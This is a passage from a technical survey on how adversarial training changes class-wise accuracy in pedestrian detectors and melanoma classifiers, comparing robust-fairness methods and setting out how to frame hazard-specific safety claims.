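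The paper reports per-class AP only under attack. With its two best methods, people had an AP of 0.31 to 0.32, compared with a mean of 0.20 to 0.23 over all classes. Cows had the lowest AP, at 0.03 to 0.09. People are also the most common class in this dataset, so the class that matters most for driving is neither the hardest nor the rarest. An AP of 0.32 would be far too low for a braking system, and the results do not show how much adversarial training reduced the detector's accuracy on people in unaltered images.

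The average loss can be much smaller with a smaller budget. In *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (2021), adversarial training at a budget of 1/255 lowered two detectors' mean AP on COCO, which has 80 classes, from 40.2 to 38.0 and from 46.8 to 45.3 on a scale of 100. These scores are again averages, and the person class contributes 1/80 of each.

*Adversarial YOLO* (2021) studies printed patches that hide a person from a detector. Adversarial training made the detector harder to fool but reduced its AP on unaltered images. The paper's alternative, which trains the detector to recognise the patches themselves, reduced AP by 1.4%. A team worried mainly about patches may therefore lose less accuracy on people by using this method, though it would not stop other kinds of attack.

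### Skin lesions

Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, used HAM10000, a collection of 10,015 skin-lesion images in seven classes. The most common class has 58 times as many images as the rarest. They note that studies of adversarial training seldom use such unbalanced data. They avoided the imbalance by selecting equal numbers of moles, benign keratoses and melanomas, with 800 images of each for training and 299 for testing.

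The full dataset has six moles for every melanoma. Adversarial training did the most damage in Hu and colleagues' experiments when the classes were imbalanced, and balancing the dataset removes that imbalance. A result from the balanced set may therefore overstate accuracy on melanoma if developers later train on the full data.

Margeloiu and colleagues studied whether adversarial training makes a network's decisions easier to interpret. They found that it produced sharper saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced an output. Some of these maps highlighted the colour variation typical of melanoma. But all the maps they show come from correctly classified images, so they provide no evidence about the melanomas a network misses.

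Li, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured accuracy on HAM10000 in *Dynamic Perturbation-Adaptive Adversarial Training on Medical Image Classification*. Adversarial training lowered average clean accuracy across three widely used networks from 75.8% to 70.4% and raised average accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 12.0% to 63.1%. Their method, which adjusts the perturbation budget for each image, kept clean accuracy at 71.9%.

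A loss of 5.4 points is compatible with a wide range of outcomes for melanoma. In a test set with the same proportions as HAM10000, where melanomas are 11% of the images, missing another 49 in every 100 melanomas could account for the whole loss. With three classes of equal size, the figure would be 16 in every 100. These are the largest losses possible if no other class changes, not estimates of what happened. Accuracy on melanoma might not have fallen at all. To find out, a developer needs the sensitivity for melanoma (the medical name for its class-wise accuracy) before and after adversarial training.

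### From a class to a hazard

The accuracy of the relevant class may still not describe the hazard, because one class can contribute to several hazards. In SMIRK, the pedestrian class contributes to both missed pedestrians and ghost braking. Class-wise accuracy for pedestrians uses only the pedestrian row of the confusion matrix, which includes the missed pedestrians, so it leaves out the false alarms, which are images of other classes in the pedestrian column.

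IoU has the opposite problem because it combines both errors. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) describes how an attacker can lower a class's IoU either by causing its pixels to be labelled as something else or by causing other pixels to be labelled as that class. The paper presents a method for computing a guaranteed lower bound on the IoU of the "person" class in Cityscapes under attack, which is difficult because people fill so few pixels. Developers can therefore obtain evidence for a single critical class. But a low IoU could mean that the network misses people or that it detects people who are not there, and a braking system would need separate bounds for the two errors.

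Some hazards depend on errors in one direction, such as mistaking a cancer for a benign lesion. *A Distributed Hybrid Quantum Convolutional Neural Network for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports on a classifier with standard training that sorts lesions into melanomas, moles and benign keratoses. Overall accuracy was 94.5%, but while the model recognised every mole, it recognised only 86% of melanomas and labelled 11% of them as benign keratosis. The other two classes are both benign, so every missed melanoma was an error of this kind.

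This is no longer true with more classes. *MelanomaNet* mislabelled 173 of 679 melanomas, but if it called some of them basal cell carcinoma, a doctor would probably still have ordered a biopsy, so the number of dangerous errors is at most 173 and could be considerably lower. Adversarial training could also change that number without changing melanoma accuracy, by shifting mistakes from one wrong label to another.

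A hazard can also be concentrated in a subgroup within a class. Suppose 95% of the melanomas in a test set are on light skin and 5% are on dark skin, and a classifier recognises 85% of the first group and 45% of the second. Its overall melanoma accuracy is 83%. Reporting accuracy by class would therefore hide the failure on dark skin, in the same way that an average over all classes can hide a weak class.

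Small objects are one such subgroup. In the newer segmentation networks that Halmosi and colleagues tested, attacks often erased small objects while leaving large ones partly intact. In one example, small birds vanished from the output but a large bird remained. On the smaller network, attacks reduced accuracy on object pixels from 86.4% to 53.0%. A score that averages IoU image by image, and so gives small objects more weight, fell from 42.3% to 7.3%. A distant pedestrian also appears small, but these figures come from everyday photographs, so a developer would have to repeat the test on road scenes at several distances.

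Pedestrians at night are another subgroup. If most test images show daylight, a detector could meet its overall target for pedestrians and still miss many people at night, when drivers are also less able to correct its mistakes.

Skin colour is a documented concern in dermatology because the HAM10000 dataset consists mostly of images of light skin. *CAMEO* (2026) therefore tests melanoma classifiers on a separate set of 100 images of dark skin, half of them melanomas. A similar test before and after adversarial training would show whether the training affects results on light and dark skin differently. But with 50 melanomas, it could detect only a large change, because a classifier that recognised 40 of them could have a true sensitivity from about 67% to 89%.

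## Equalising classes versus protecting a chosen class

A team that finds a weak class in an adversarially trained model can either narrow the accuracy gaps between classes (equalising) or raise one chosen class to the accuracy its use requires (protecting). Research on robust fairness mostly aims to equalise, and judges success by worst-class accuracy. Protecting is closer to hazard analysis, in which the team identifies a specific class and sets the accuracy it must reach.

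Two experiments by Benz and colleagues show that a model can equalise its classes or protect a chosen class without doing both. In the first, they adjusted the weights of all classes during adversarial training, which cut the gap between the weakest class's accuracy and the average from about 30 percentage points to about 10. Overall clean accuracy was 75%, so the weakest class was still only about 65% accurate. In the second, they gave a single class a very large weight under standard training. Its accuracy rose to 97%, while the other nine classes averaged 57%.

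Class accuracies can also become more equal when strong classes lose more accuracy than weak ones. This happened with WAT, a method described below, in CIFAR-100 tests by Zhao and colleagues. Compared with plain adversarial training, WAT reduced the standard deviation of clean accuracy across classes from 16.7 to 13.2 points, but it also lowered average clean accuracy from 57.2% to 46.0% and the average for the worst tenth of classes from 29.3% to 25.6%.

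### Changing class weights and perturbation budgets

Most equalising methods change how much each class counts in training, how strongly the training attack alters its images, or both. In the simplest version, Benz and colleagues raised the weight of every class with below-average accuracy by 0.05 after each epoch and lowered the weight of the others by the same amount. The most vulnerable class gained about 7 points of accuracy under attack, but overall robust accuracy fell from 48.8% to 40.2%, so the other nine classes lost about 10 points each on average.

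Xu and colleagues proposed Fair Robust Learning (FRL), which treats clean error separately from boundary error (correct answers that an attack can overturn). One version of FRL uses reweighting.

1. Start from an adversarially trained model and measure both errors for each class on held-out images (300 per class).
2. Compute how far each class's error exceeds the average by more than an allowed margin τ, which Xu and colleagues set at 5 or 7 points.
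3. Change the weight φ of that error in the training loss in proportion to the excess: φ ← φ + 0.05 · (class error − average error − τ). The weight starts at zero and cannot become negative.
4. Train with the new weights, then measure again.

Suppose a class has a clean error of 33.8%, the average is 15.5% and τ is 5 points. The excess is 13.3 points, so the weight rises by 0.05 × 0.133, or about 0.007. It keeps rising as long as the class is outside the margin.

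Reweighting helped with clean errors but did little for boundary errors. Xu and colleagues therefore added a second step, called remargin, which gives classes with large boundary errors a larger perturbation budget in training, up to 16/255. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results with τ at 5 points, converted from errors to accuracies.

| Training method | Clean, mean | Clean, worst class | Robust, mean | Robust, worst class |
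|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 84.5% | 66.2% | 43.6% | 17.3% |
| FRL, reweighting only | 84.0% | 77.5% | 42.4% | 26.7% |
| FRL, larger budgets only | 83.1% | 75.1% | 48.1% | 24.5% |
| FRL, both | 83.0% | 73.2% | 47.3% | 30.5% |

Reweighting alone raised worst-class clean accuracy by 11 points and lowered the average by only half a point, so a team concerned mainly with ordinary inputs would choose it. A team concerned with attacks would choose the combination. None of the three variants met its constraint on the test images. With reweighting alone, the worst class's clean error was 6.5 points above average, over the 5-point limit, and its boundary error was 12.6 points above average.

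*CFA* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) does the opposite and gives hard classes smaller budgets. It sets the budget for class k to (λ + tₖ) · ε, where tₖ is the class's robust accuracy on the training images in the previous epoch and λ is a constant, usually 0.5. With ε at 8/255, a class with 30% robust accuracy gets a budget of 6.4/255 and a class with 70% gets 9.6/255. If a class's budget is too small, its training accuracy soon rises, which raises its budget again. CFA also adjusts the TRADES weight to put more emphasis on clean accuracy and less on robustness for hard classes.

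FRL raises the worst class's budget and CFA lowers it, yet both improve that class's accuracy under attack. Wei and colleagues explain this by the stage of training. They trained eight CIFAR-10 models with budgets from 2/255 to 16/255 and tested them all at 8/255. Around epochs 101 to 120, when overall robustness peaked, training budgets above 8/255 made the hard classes easier to attack. By epochs 181 to 200, the models had begun to overfit, fitting their training images at the expense of new ones, and larger budgets helped every class. On this account, FRL's larger budgets work by reducing overfitting in the hard classes. But they raised the budget for all classes together, whereas FRL raises it only for some. Giving one class a larger budget than its neighbours also pushes the decision boundary away from that class, so reduced overfitting may be only part of the reason.

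DAFA takes account of which classes resemble each other. Lee and colleagues observed that attacked cat images are mostly labelled as dogs and other animals, so weakening the training of cars and ships, as earlier methods do, does little to improve accuracy on cats. DAFA instead sets weights and budgets to favour a hard class over its close neighbours. The earlier three-class example, with means of −4, 0 and 3 and boundaries at −2 and 1.5, shows why. Moving the nearer boundary from 1.5 to 1.7 raises the middle class's accuracy by 2.2 points and lowers the right class's by 3.0 points. Getting the same gain from the far boundary would require moving it from −2 to about −3.3, which would lower the left class's accuracy by more than 20 points.

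*Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduces Balance Adversarial Training (BAT), which adjusts the attack for each image. During training, the attack stops as soon as the model misclassifies the image, and the model learns from the last version it classified correctly and the first it misclassified. Images that are easy to attack are therefore altered less, which probably explains why BAT keeps more clean accuracy than most methods. A second term in the loss discourages the model from assigning attacked images mainly to a few wrong classes.

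### Training for the worst class or the worst mixture

Another approach, described in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, is worst-class adversarial training (WAT), which minimises the largest robust loss of any class instead of the average loss. Training on only one class at a time would leave the others out, so WAT uses the Hedge algorithm, which keeps a weight for every class and gradually shifts weight towards those with higher losses.

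The same paper proposes CODAT, which lies between the average and the worst class. During training it looks for the mixture of classes that gives the highest expected loss, but allows only mixtures within a set distance of the actual one, measured by the χ²-divergence. If the classes are equally common, the limit on the divergence is ρ, and no class's weight reaches zero, the highest possible loss is

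mean class loss + √ρ · standard deviation of the class losses

A larger ρ therefore penalises inequality between classes more heavily. For example, if four classes have losses of 10, 20, 30 and 60 and ρ is 0.25, the mean is 30, the standard deviation is 18.7, and the worst permitted mixture has a loss of 39.4. In that mixture the weakest class has a weight of 45% and the strongest 12%. Plain adversarial training would minimise the mean of 30, while WAT would focus on the class with a loss of 60.

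Both targets use robust loss, which combines mistakes on unaltered images with mistakes that only an attack can cause. Reducing the worst class's robust loss therefore may not restore its accuracy on unaltered images.

### Changing how soft the labels are

Zhao and colleagues' method, Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation (ABSLD), adjusts the labels used to train a small "student" network to imitate a larger robust "teacher". These soft labels are the teacher's confidence in each class, such as 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for deer. A setting called the temperature controls how soft they are. A temperature of 0.5 sharpens these labels to 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, while a temperature of 5 flattens them to 0.41, 0.32 and 0.28. Sharper labels make the student learn a class more intensively.

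ABSLD gives each class its own temperature and updates it after every epoch:

Tₖ ← Tₖ − η · (Rₖ − R̄) / maxⱼ |Rⱼ − R̄|

Rₖ is the student's loss on class k, R̄ is the mean over all classes and η is a step size, initially 0.1. Suppose four classes have losses of 0.5, 0.8, 1.1 and 2.0, so the mean is 1.1 and the largest deviation is 0.9. If all temperatures start at 1, they become 1.07, 1.03, 1.00 and 0.90, and the hardest class gets the sharpest labels. The method keeps separate temperatures for unaltered and attacked images because a class can be hard in one set and not in the other.

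A simpler experiment supports the idea. Zhao and colleagues first trained a ResNet-18 with equally softened labels for every class, then with sharper labels for hard classes and softer labels for easy ones. Accuracy under a PGD attack rose from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1% on the two hardest classes, while average robust accuracy hardly changed.

### What the methods recover

Zhao and colleagues compared all of these methods except CODAT on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18. The robust accuracy figures are for AutoAttack at 8/255. ABSLD builds on RSLAD, a teacher-student method that makes no adjustment for class.

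| Training method | Clean, mean | Clean, worst class | Robust, mean | Robust, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.6% | 86.3% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD adversarial training | 84.0% | 63.9% | 46.4% | 16.8% |
| FRL | 82.3% | 64.6% | 46.5% | 28.1% |
| CFA | 78.6% | 63.6% | 50.4% | 26.7% |
| DAFA | 82.1% | 67.6% | 48.1% | 29.0% |
| BAT | 86.7% | 72.3% | 48.2% | 20.7% |
| WAT | 81.1% | 69.4% | 46.0% | 29.5% |
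| RSLAD | 82.9% | 66.3% | 51.3% | 25.5% |
| ABSLD | 83.0% | 68.1% | 50.3% | 31.0% |

ABSLD nearly doubled the worst class's accuracy under attack, from 16.8% to 31.0%, and also raised the average. Most of the worst-class gain came from having a teacher, since RSLAD alone reached 25.5%. The class temperatures added the other 5.5 points but lowered the average by one point. Combining ABSLD with class-specific weights and budgets raised the worst class's accuracy to 35.0%, with an average of 49.2%.

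The recovery on unaltered images was much smaller. Plain adversarial training lowered worst-class clean accuracy by 22.4 points, of which ABSLD restored 4.2 and BAT 8.4. In the weakest class, the standard model misclassified about 14 images in 100, compared with 28 for BAT and 32 for ABSLD. A claim that the model correctly classifies at least 80% of ordinary inputs in every class would therefore hold for the standard model but for none of the hardened ones. A safety team cannot assume that an equalising method has restored the evidence it had before hardening, even if the security team reports a large improvement in the worst class.

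The results on CIFAR-100 are similar. BAT raised the clean accuracy of the worst tenth of classes from 29.3% to 34.4%, and ABSLD raised it to 31.9%, both below the standard model's 53.8%. Under AutoAttack, ABSLD had the highest accuracy on the worst tenth, at 5.6%.

The comparison may be unfair to some of the methods. Zhao and colleagues found a worst-class clean accuracy of 64.6% for FRL with reweighting and larger budgets, while Xu and colleagues reported 73.2%, Sun and colleagues 73.1% and Wei and colleagues 71.4%, all with similar networks. Zhao and colleagues chose which epoch's model to report by its robust accuracy, which does not favour clean accuracy, but Wei and colleagues did the same. Even Xu and colleagues' best result, 77.5% with reweighting alone, is 11 points below their standard model's 88.7% on its weakest class.

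BAT shows the reverse pattern, keeping more of its advantage on clean images than under attack. For the worst class, Sun and colleagues reported 74.1% clean accuracy and 29.7% robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. Zhao and colleagues measured 72.3% and 22.7% with the same kind of attack.

### Worst-class accuracy changes from epoch to epoch

A model's worst-class accuracy also depends on when training stops. In Wei and colleagues' plain adversarial training, it often changed by nearly 10 points from one epoch to the next between epochs 101 and 120, while overall robust accuracy changed by less than one point. Overall robust accuracy peaked at 53.2% at epoch 108, when the worst class had 23.5%. Two epochs later, the figures were 52.6% and 28.1%. A developer who chose the epoch 108 model for its higher average would have gained 0.6 points overall but lost 4.6 points in the worst class.

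Wei and colleagues reduced these swings by averaging the network's weights over many epochs, leaving out any epoch in which the worst class fell below 20% robust accuracy on a validation set. Worst-class accuracy then changed by less than one point between neighbouring epochs. Compared with ordinary weight averaging, leaving out these epochs raised worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack from 21.3% to 23.1% and lowered average accuracy by 0.3 points. The validation set has only 100 images per class, so a measured accuracy of 20% has a standard error of 4 points, and the filter will sometimes keep or reject the wrong epoch.

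Results also vary between training runs. The standard deviation of worst-class clean accuracy was 1.6 points over five runs of plain adversarial training, and 2.4 points for FRL. In the table above, ABSLD leads WAT by 1.5 points in worst-class accuracy under attack, which is no larger than this variation and so is weak evidence that ABSLD is better. The 14-point gap between BAT and the standard model on clean images is far too large to be explained by variation between runs.

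When a safety claim concerns a named class, the developer should choose the epoch by that class's accuracy and must then test the chosen model on fresh images. Accuracy fluctuates from epoch to epoch, so reporting the best of a hundred figures would overstate the accuracy the class will have in use.

### Giving one important class more weight

Benz and colleagues are among the few to have tried protecting a chosen class. They trained a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 using standard training, without attacks, and multiplied the loss on cats, usually the hardest class, by a fixed factor. The last two columns can be calculated from their figures because the test set has 1,000 images of each class.

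| Weight on cats | Accuracy on cats | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the other nine | Missed cats per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.7% | 92.9% | 93.9% | 163 |
| 10 | 84.1% | 90.8% | 91.5% | 159 |
| 20 | 84.6% | 89.1% | 89.6% | 154 |
| 50 | 93.1% | 80.2% | 78.8% | 69 |
| 100 | 97.0% | 60.9% | 56.9% | 30 |

Weights of 10 and 20 barely helped, although they already lowered the accuracy of the other classes. If the application required 93%, the team would need a weight of about 50, which lowers accuracy on the other nine classes by an average of 15 points. At a weight of 100, the model misses 133 fewer cats than at the start but makes about 3,300 more mistakes on the other classes.

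Equalising did better than moderate weights in the same paper. With the adaptive scheme described above, also under standard training, the weakest class was less than 3 points below the average of 91.1%, which puts it at 88% or higher. Its accuracy rose by about 4 points, while overall accuracy fell by 1.8 points. It is unclear why small adaptive changes achieved more than a fixed weight of 20, but the result suggests that a team should try an equalising method before giving one class a very large weight.

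Accuracy on cats, or recall, does not count false alarms, so a model that labelled every image "cat" would score 100%. Benz and colleagues give no false-alarm figures for the weighted models, but their results imply an upper limit. At a weight of 100, the model mislabelled about 3,880 of the 9,000 images of other classes. If it labelled all of these as cats, its false-alarm rate would be 43%, and only one in five of the images it labelled "cat" would show a cat. The true rate is lower if some of the mistakes were between other classes, but a heavy weight on cats makes "cat" the most likely wrong answer.

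In a braking system, using weighting to raise recall on pedestrians would also cause more ghost braking. A developer can make the same trade-off without retraining by lowering the confidence threshold for reporting a pedestrian. Weighting is only worthwhile if it gives fewer false alarms than a lower threshold at the same recall, so a team should compare the two.

Under adversarial training, the choice of which error to weight also matters. Xu and colleagues raised the weight on boundary error for one class, deer, to as much as 4.5 times that of the other classes, which lowered its boundary error but raised its clean error. Protecting pedestrians this way would make correctly classified images harder to attack, but the model would miss more pedestrians in ordinary driving. When Xu and colleagues instead raised the perturbation budget for deer to as much as 2.5 times the original, they reported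 that boundary error fell without a rise in clean error. For a safety claim, the more direct remedy is to put extra weight on the class's clean error, which FRL allows because it weights clean and boundary error separately.

### Weighting particular mistakes

Class weights cannot distinguish a dangerous mistake from a harmless one. The usual training loss depends only on the model's confidence in the correct class, so multiplying it by a weight penalises a pedestrian labelled as a cyclist as much as one labelled as clear road. Cost-sensitive training can make the distinction. It starts from a table of costs C(y, z), one for each way of labelling an image of class y as class z. With an attacker added, the aim becomes

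min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of C(y, f(x + δ)) ]

The attacker now looks for the mistake with the highest penalty within the perturbation budget. Training needs a smooth approximation of this penalty, because it jumps when the predicted label changes.

One of the two braking models in the first section labels 8 pedestrians as cyclists and 2 as clear road, while the other labels 2 as cyclists and 8 as clear road. If the penalty is 1 for mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist and 100 for mistaking one for clear road, the first model's penalties total 208 and the second's total 802. A table of such penalties can also include one for braking when the road is clear, which limits false alarms during training. Someone still has to justify the numbers, and a low total does not prove that any particular type of mistake is rare enough.

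None of the methods in Zhao and colleagues' comparison uses such a table, and two of them could work against it. BAT encourages attacked images to spread evenly across the wrong classes. If attacks on a braking system mostly made it mistake pedestrians for cyclists, spreading the errors evenly would make it mistake more pedestrians for clear road. DAFA concentrates on the boundary between a hard class and the classes most like it. For pedestrians, that might be the boundary with cyclists, where mistakes do little harm.

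If two classes lead to the same action, a team may be able to merge them. Sun and colleagues tested how much similar classes hurt the worst class's accuracy by removing some from CIFAR-10. Without birds, cats, deer and dogs, the worst class's clean accuracy after adversarial training rose from 68.5% to 93.6%, and its robust accuracy from 18.8% to 50.7%. Removing four easy classes instead changed both by about one percentage point. A driving system must still detect cyclists, but if it brakes for cyclists and pedestrians alike, it could use a single class for both and would not need to tell them apart. However, it could then no longer respond differently to the two.

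### Hard images within a class

Equalising methods make the model learn more from hard classes, but learning more from hard images may have opposite effects on clean and robust accuracy. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, rated each training image's difficulty by how often the model misclassified it during training, so a hard image can belong to any class.

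In their theory, Lee and colleagues assume that a normal image has a strong feature that an attacker cannot reverse, while a hard image has only weak features and some peculiarity that the model can memorise. The memorised feature is only weakly informative on new images. Suppose its average value is 0.25 in the direction of the correct class and the attacker can shift it by 0.5. An attack can then move it to −0.25, which points away from the correct class. The more hard images the training set contains, the more the model relies on this feature. Lee and colleagues proved that, in this setting, adding hard images raises clean accuracy but lowers robust accuracy on new hard images, and lowers both on normal images.

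The experiments partly support the theory. When Lee and colleagues removed the hardest 10,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, overall robust accuracy rose from 51.8% to 53.4%, but clean accuracy fell from 87.2% to 84.7%. Removing the easiest 10,000 lowered robust accuracy to 49.7% and left clean accuracy unchanged. They also found that a model trained with the hardest 5,000 images classified nearly all of them correctly under attack, while a model trained without them classified none correctly. This suggests that the first model had memorised them.

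They recommend softening the labels of hard images in proportion to difficulty instead of removing the images. This raised robust accuracy to 54.0% and kept clean accuracy at 87.1%. ABSLD, by contrast, sharpens the labels of hard classes. The results are compatible because a hard class can contain many easy images, and because ABSLD aims to improve accuracy on the worst class while this method aims to improve the average. The study reports only averages over all classes, so it is unknown whether softening the labels of hard images helps or harms the weakest class.

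For a safety-critical class, the hard images may be the ones that matter most. If the hardest pedestrians in a training set are people in dark clothes at night, removing those images could improve the model's average robustness but make it miss more of these pedestrians, even without an attack. A team that removes or softens hard images should check which classes and conditions the images come from, and test clean accuracy under those conditions separately.

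## What a hazard-specific claim says and why an average cannot support it

A team that has hardened a classifier might argue that the model is acceptably safe and secure because it meets its targets for average clean accuracy and average robust accuracy. Both averages may be correct, but the conclusion follows only if four unstated premises are also true.

- Each average represents every class.
- All errors do equal harm.
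- The test data have the same mix of cases as the model will meet in use.
- Both figures describe the same model, the hardened one.

### Testing the premises

Reporting average robust accuracy alongside average clean accuracy still does not reveal whether a model fails on a particular class. With ten equally common classes, a model that misclassifies every pedestrian, with or without an attack, could still have 90% clean accuracy and 50% robust accuracy if the other nine classes averaged 100% clean accuracy and about 56% robust accuracy.

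Some errors do more harm than others, and some harmful errors do not lower classification accuracy at all. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) discusses a car that has to obey road signs. If its detector misses a stop sign, the car may enter a junction at speed. If the detector reports a sign that isn't there, the car may stop without warning and be hit from behind. The detector may also read a sign correctly but put it in the wrong place, which classification accuracy does not count as an error. On a motorway, the car might then obey a sign meant only for vehicles taking the exit, and stop on the main carriageway.

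A model's average accuracy depends on the mix of cases, so it can change even when the model doesn't. Suppose a hardened model recognises 60% of pedestrians and 97% of everything else. Its average accuracy is 96.3% on a test set with 2% pedestrians, but 89.6% in a city centre where pedestrians make up 20% of the cases. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of models that predict deaths among COVID-19 patients in intensive care. These models are highly sensitive to hospitals' admission criteria, which vary with demand and capacity. Test results from one hospital may therefore not apply to another, or to the same hospital once it fills up.

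One argument can easily combine figures from two different models, because teams often add security late. Guidance from the University of York warns that developers of autonomous technologies may focus on functionality first and add assurance and security step by step, which makes safety and security harder to assess. A report on Zhao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models, for example, could pair the standard model's 94.6% clean accuracy with the PGD-trained model's 46.4% robust accuracy, although the PGD-trained model's clean accuracy was only 84.0%.

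Old test results also depend on settings that the team tuned to the old weights. Borg and colleagues set SMIRK's detection threshold at a confidence of 0.448 to keep false positives under their limit. A hardened detector would produce different confidence scores, so the same threshold could cause more misses, more false positives or both.

### When an average is the right figure

The best case for an average is a decision about total expected cost. The average then has to weight each error by its frequency and its harm:

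expected cost = Σ P(y) · P(z | y) · C(y, z)

P(y) is how often class y occurs in use, P(z | y) is the share of class y that the model labels as z, and C(y, z) is the harm from labeling class y as z. The sum runs over all pairs of classes.

Suppose a hospital is comparing two classifiers on 1,000 skin lesions, of which 50 are malignant. Classifier A misses 5 cancers and raises 95 false alarms. Classifier B misses 8 cancers and raises 19 false alarms, so it is more accurate (97.3% compared with 90.0%). If one missed cancer is as harmful as 100 unnecessary biopsies, A's errors cause less total harm, equivalent to 595 unnecessary biopsies compared with 819 for B. If one missed cancer is only as harmful as 20 unnecessary biopsies, B's errors cause less harm (179 compared with 195). The better choice switches from B to A when a missed cancer is as harmful as about 25 unnecessary biopsies.

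To use this reasoning in a safety argument, the hospital would have to justify the costs, know the class frequencies and accept that fewer biopsies can make up for more missed cancers. A limit on missed cancers rules out that trade-off. If the hospital tolerates at most 6 missed cancers in 50, classifier B fails whatever a biopsy costs.

Combining clean and robust accuracy into one figure also requires an estimate of how often attacks occur. Adversarial training adds errors on unaltered inputs and removes errors on attacked ones. It therefore reduces total errors only if the share of inputs under attack is greater than

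extra clean errors / (extra clean errors + avoided robust errors)

The table applies this formula to the class errors that Xu and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, where the standard model misclassified every attacked image.

| Class | Extra errors per 100 unaltered images | Errors avoided per 100 attacked images | Break-even share under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4.3 | 65.7 | 6% |
| Mean of all ten | 10.4 | 44.7 | 19% |
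| Cat | 23.5 | 17.3 | 58% |

If attackers altered a quarter of the images in every class, adversarial training would reduce total errors but increase errors on cats. A team that cared most about classifying cats correctly would be better off without adversarial training unless attackers altered more than half of the cat images.

Averages are still useful alongside limits for each hazard. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a model also needs acceptable overall performance, because a safe system can still be unfit for its purpose.

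### When a backup catches the miss

A classifier's miss does not always lead to harm, because a later video frame, another sensor or a person may catch it. Hawkins and colleagues allow developers to demand less of a classifier if the rest of the system provides such a backup. How much less depends on how often the two fail together:

share missed by both = share the classifier misses × share of those misses that the backup also misses

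Suppose a classifier misses 10% of pedestrians and a second sensor misses 5%. If their failures are independent, 0.5% of pedestrians go undetected by both. But the second sensor might miss 40% of the pedestrians that the classifier misses, for instance because they are far away or partly hidden. Then 4% go undetected by both, eight times as many, although the second sensor's overall miss rate is still 5%.

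Successive video frames are a weak backup because they show the same person in the same clothes and light. In SMIRK's tests, misses clustered within sequences. The system includes a "safety cage", a second network that rejects images unlike its training data. With the cage active, SMIRK missed about 2% of the pedestrian images within 80 metres. If the misses were independent, fewer than 0.4% of five-frame sequences would contain two or more, but Borg and colleagues measured 2.3%.

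SMIRK also treats an object as an anomaly in every later frame once the cage has rejected it, even by mistake, so a correct detection in those frames cannot trigger the brakes.

A second sensor only protects against misses if it can trigger the brakes by itself. SMIRK brakes only if the radar detects an object on a collision course, the camera network recognises a pedestrian, and the cage accepts the image. Requiring all three reduces ghost braking but increases missed pedestrians. Letting either sensor trigger the brakes alone would have the opposite effect.

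A dermatologist who examines only the lesions that a classifier flags will never see a melanoma it labelled benign. One who examines every lesion may still defer to the label. Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to take this tendency, called automation bias, into account. The relevant measure is the share of the classifier's missed melanomas that dermatologists catch after seeing the wrong label.

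A team that relies on a backup should therefore test it on the inputs that the hardened classifier misses. Results for the old classifier's misses may not carry over, since adversarial training can change which inputs the model gets wrong. If the team also makes a security claim, it has to find out whether one attack can defeat both the classifier and the backup. For example, tracking across frames might not help against a printed patch that hides a person from a camera, because the patch would stay in view, but the patch might have no effect on a radar.

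### The parts of a hazard-specific claim

A claim about one hazard needs seven parts.

| Part | What it specifies | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The state of the system that can lead to harm | The team limits an error that does little harm |
| Contributing error | The wrong output, and the unit for counting it | Dangerous and harmless mistakes count alike |
| Operating conditions | Places, light, weather, distances, equipment and people | Readers apply daylight results to the night |
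| Limit | The highest acceptable error rate | No test result could refute the claim |
| Confidence | How strongly the test supports the limit | A small, lucky test is enough |
| Model version | The weights, thresholds and surrounding components | Results for the old model pass for the new one |
| Attacker | Whether anyone is trying to cause the error, and how | Readers take a safety figure for a security figure |

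For a missed pedestrian, a complete claim could read as follows, with invented numbers:

> The car may fail to brake for a pedestrian in its path if the detector does not report the pedestrian in time. In daylight, on dry roads and at speeds up to 50 km/h, the hardened detector, version 2.1, makes this error in at most 1 in 1,000 encounters when nobody is trying to fool it (95% confidence).

For a missed malignancy:

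> A patient's melanoma may go untreated if the classifier labels it benign. With 95% confidence, version 3.0 of the hardened classifier labels at most 5% of melanomas as benign in unaltered close-up photographs of adults taken with the clinic's two camera models. The limit applies separately to light and dark skin.

It matters a lot whether misses are counted per image or per pedestrian. At ten frames a second, a four-second approach to a pedestrian produces 40 images. A detector that misses 7% of images might miss about 3 images of every pedestrian, which would probably be harmless, or it might miss 7% of pedestrians in all 40 images, which could be fatal.

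A security claim can use the same hazard and error, but it must describe the attack and usually needs its own limit. For the skin-lesion classifier, it might cover an attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 2/255 before the image reaches the model. For the car, it might cover printed patches of a stated size on a pedestrian's clothing. Meeting one of these claims is not evidence of meeting the other.

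### From a hazard to a component requirement

AMLAS, the guidance by Hawkins and colleagues, has a procedure for deriving a component's requirements from the hazards of the whole system.

1. The safety team identifies the system's hazards and sets an acceptable level of risk, for example by comparison with an existing system.
2. It works out which outputs of the machine-learning component could contribute to each hazard, and writes a requirement in ordinary terms. For example, from 50 metres away, a detector must identify pedestrians on or close to a crossing.
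3. It adjusts the requirement for any backups and human oversight.
4. The developers translate it into measurable requirements for the model's performance and robustness.
5. Experts review the translation, or the team uses a simulation to check that a model meeting the requirements would keep the system safe.

The team then analyses the finished model's outputs for new kinds of failure and, if it finds any, goes back to the hazard assessment. This step is worth repeating after adversarial training, since the training can change which classes a model confuses.

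Paterson and colleagues work through the procedure for stop signs. They first set an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, for instance by comparison with a careful human driver. They divide this by the number of signs the car passes in that distance to get a limit per sign. The camera records many frames of each sign, so they then consider how many frames need a correct detection and how far away the car must be to stop comfortably.

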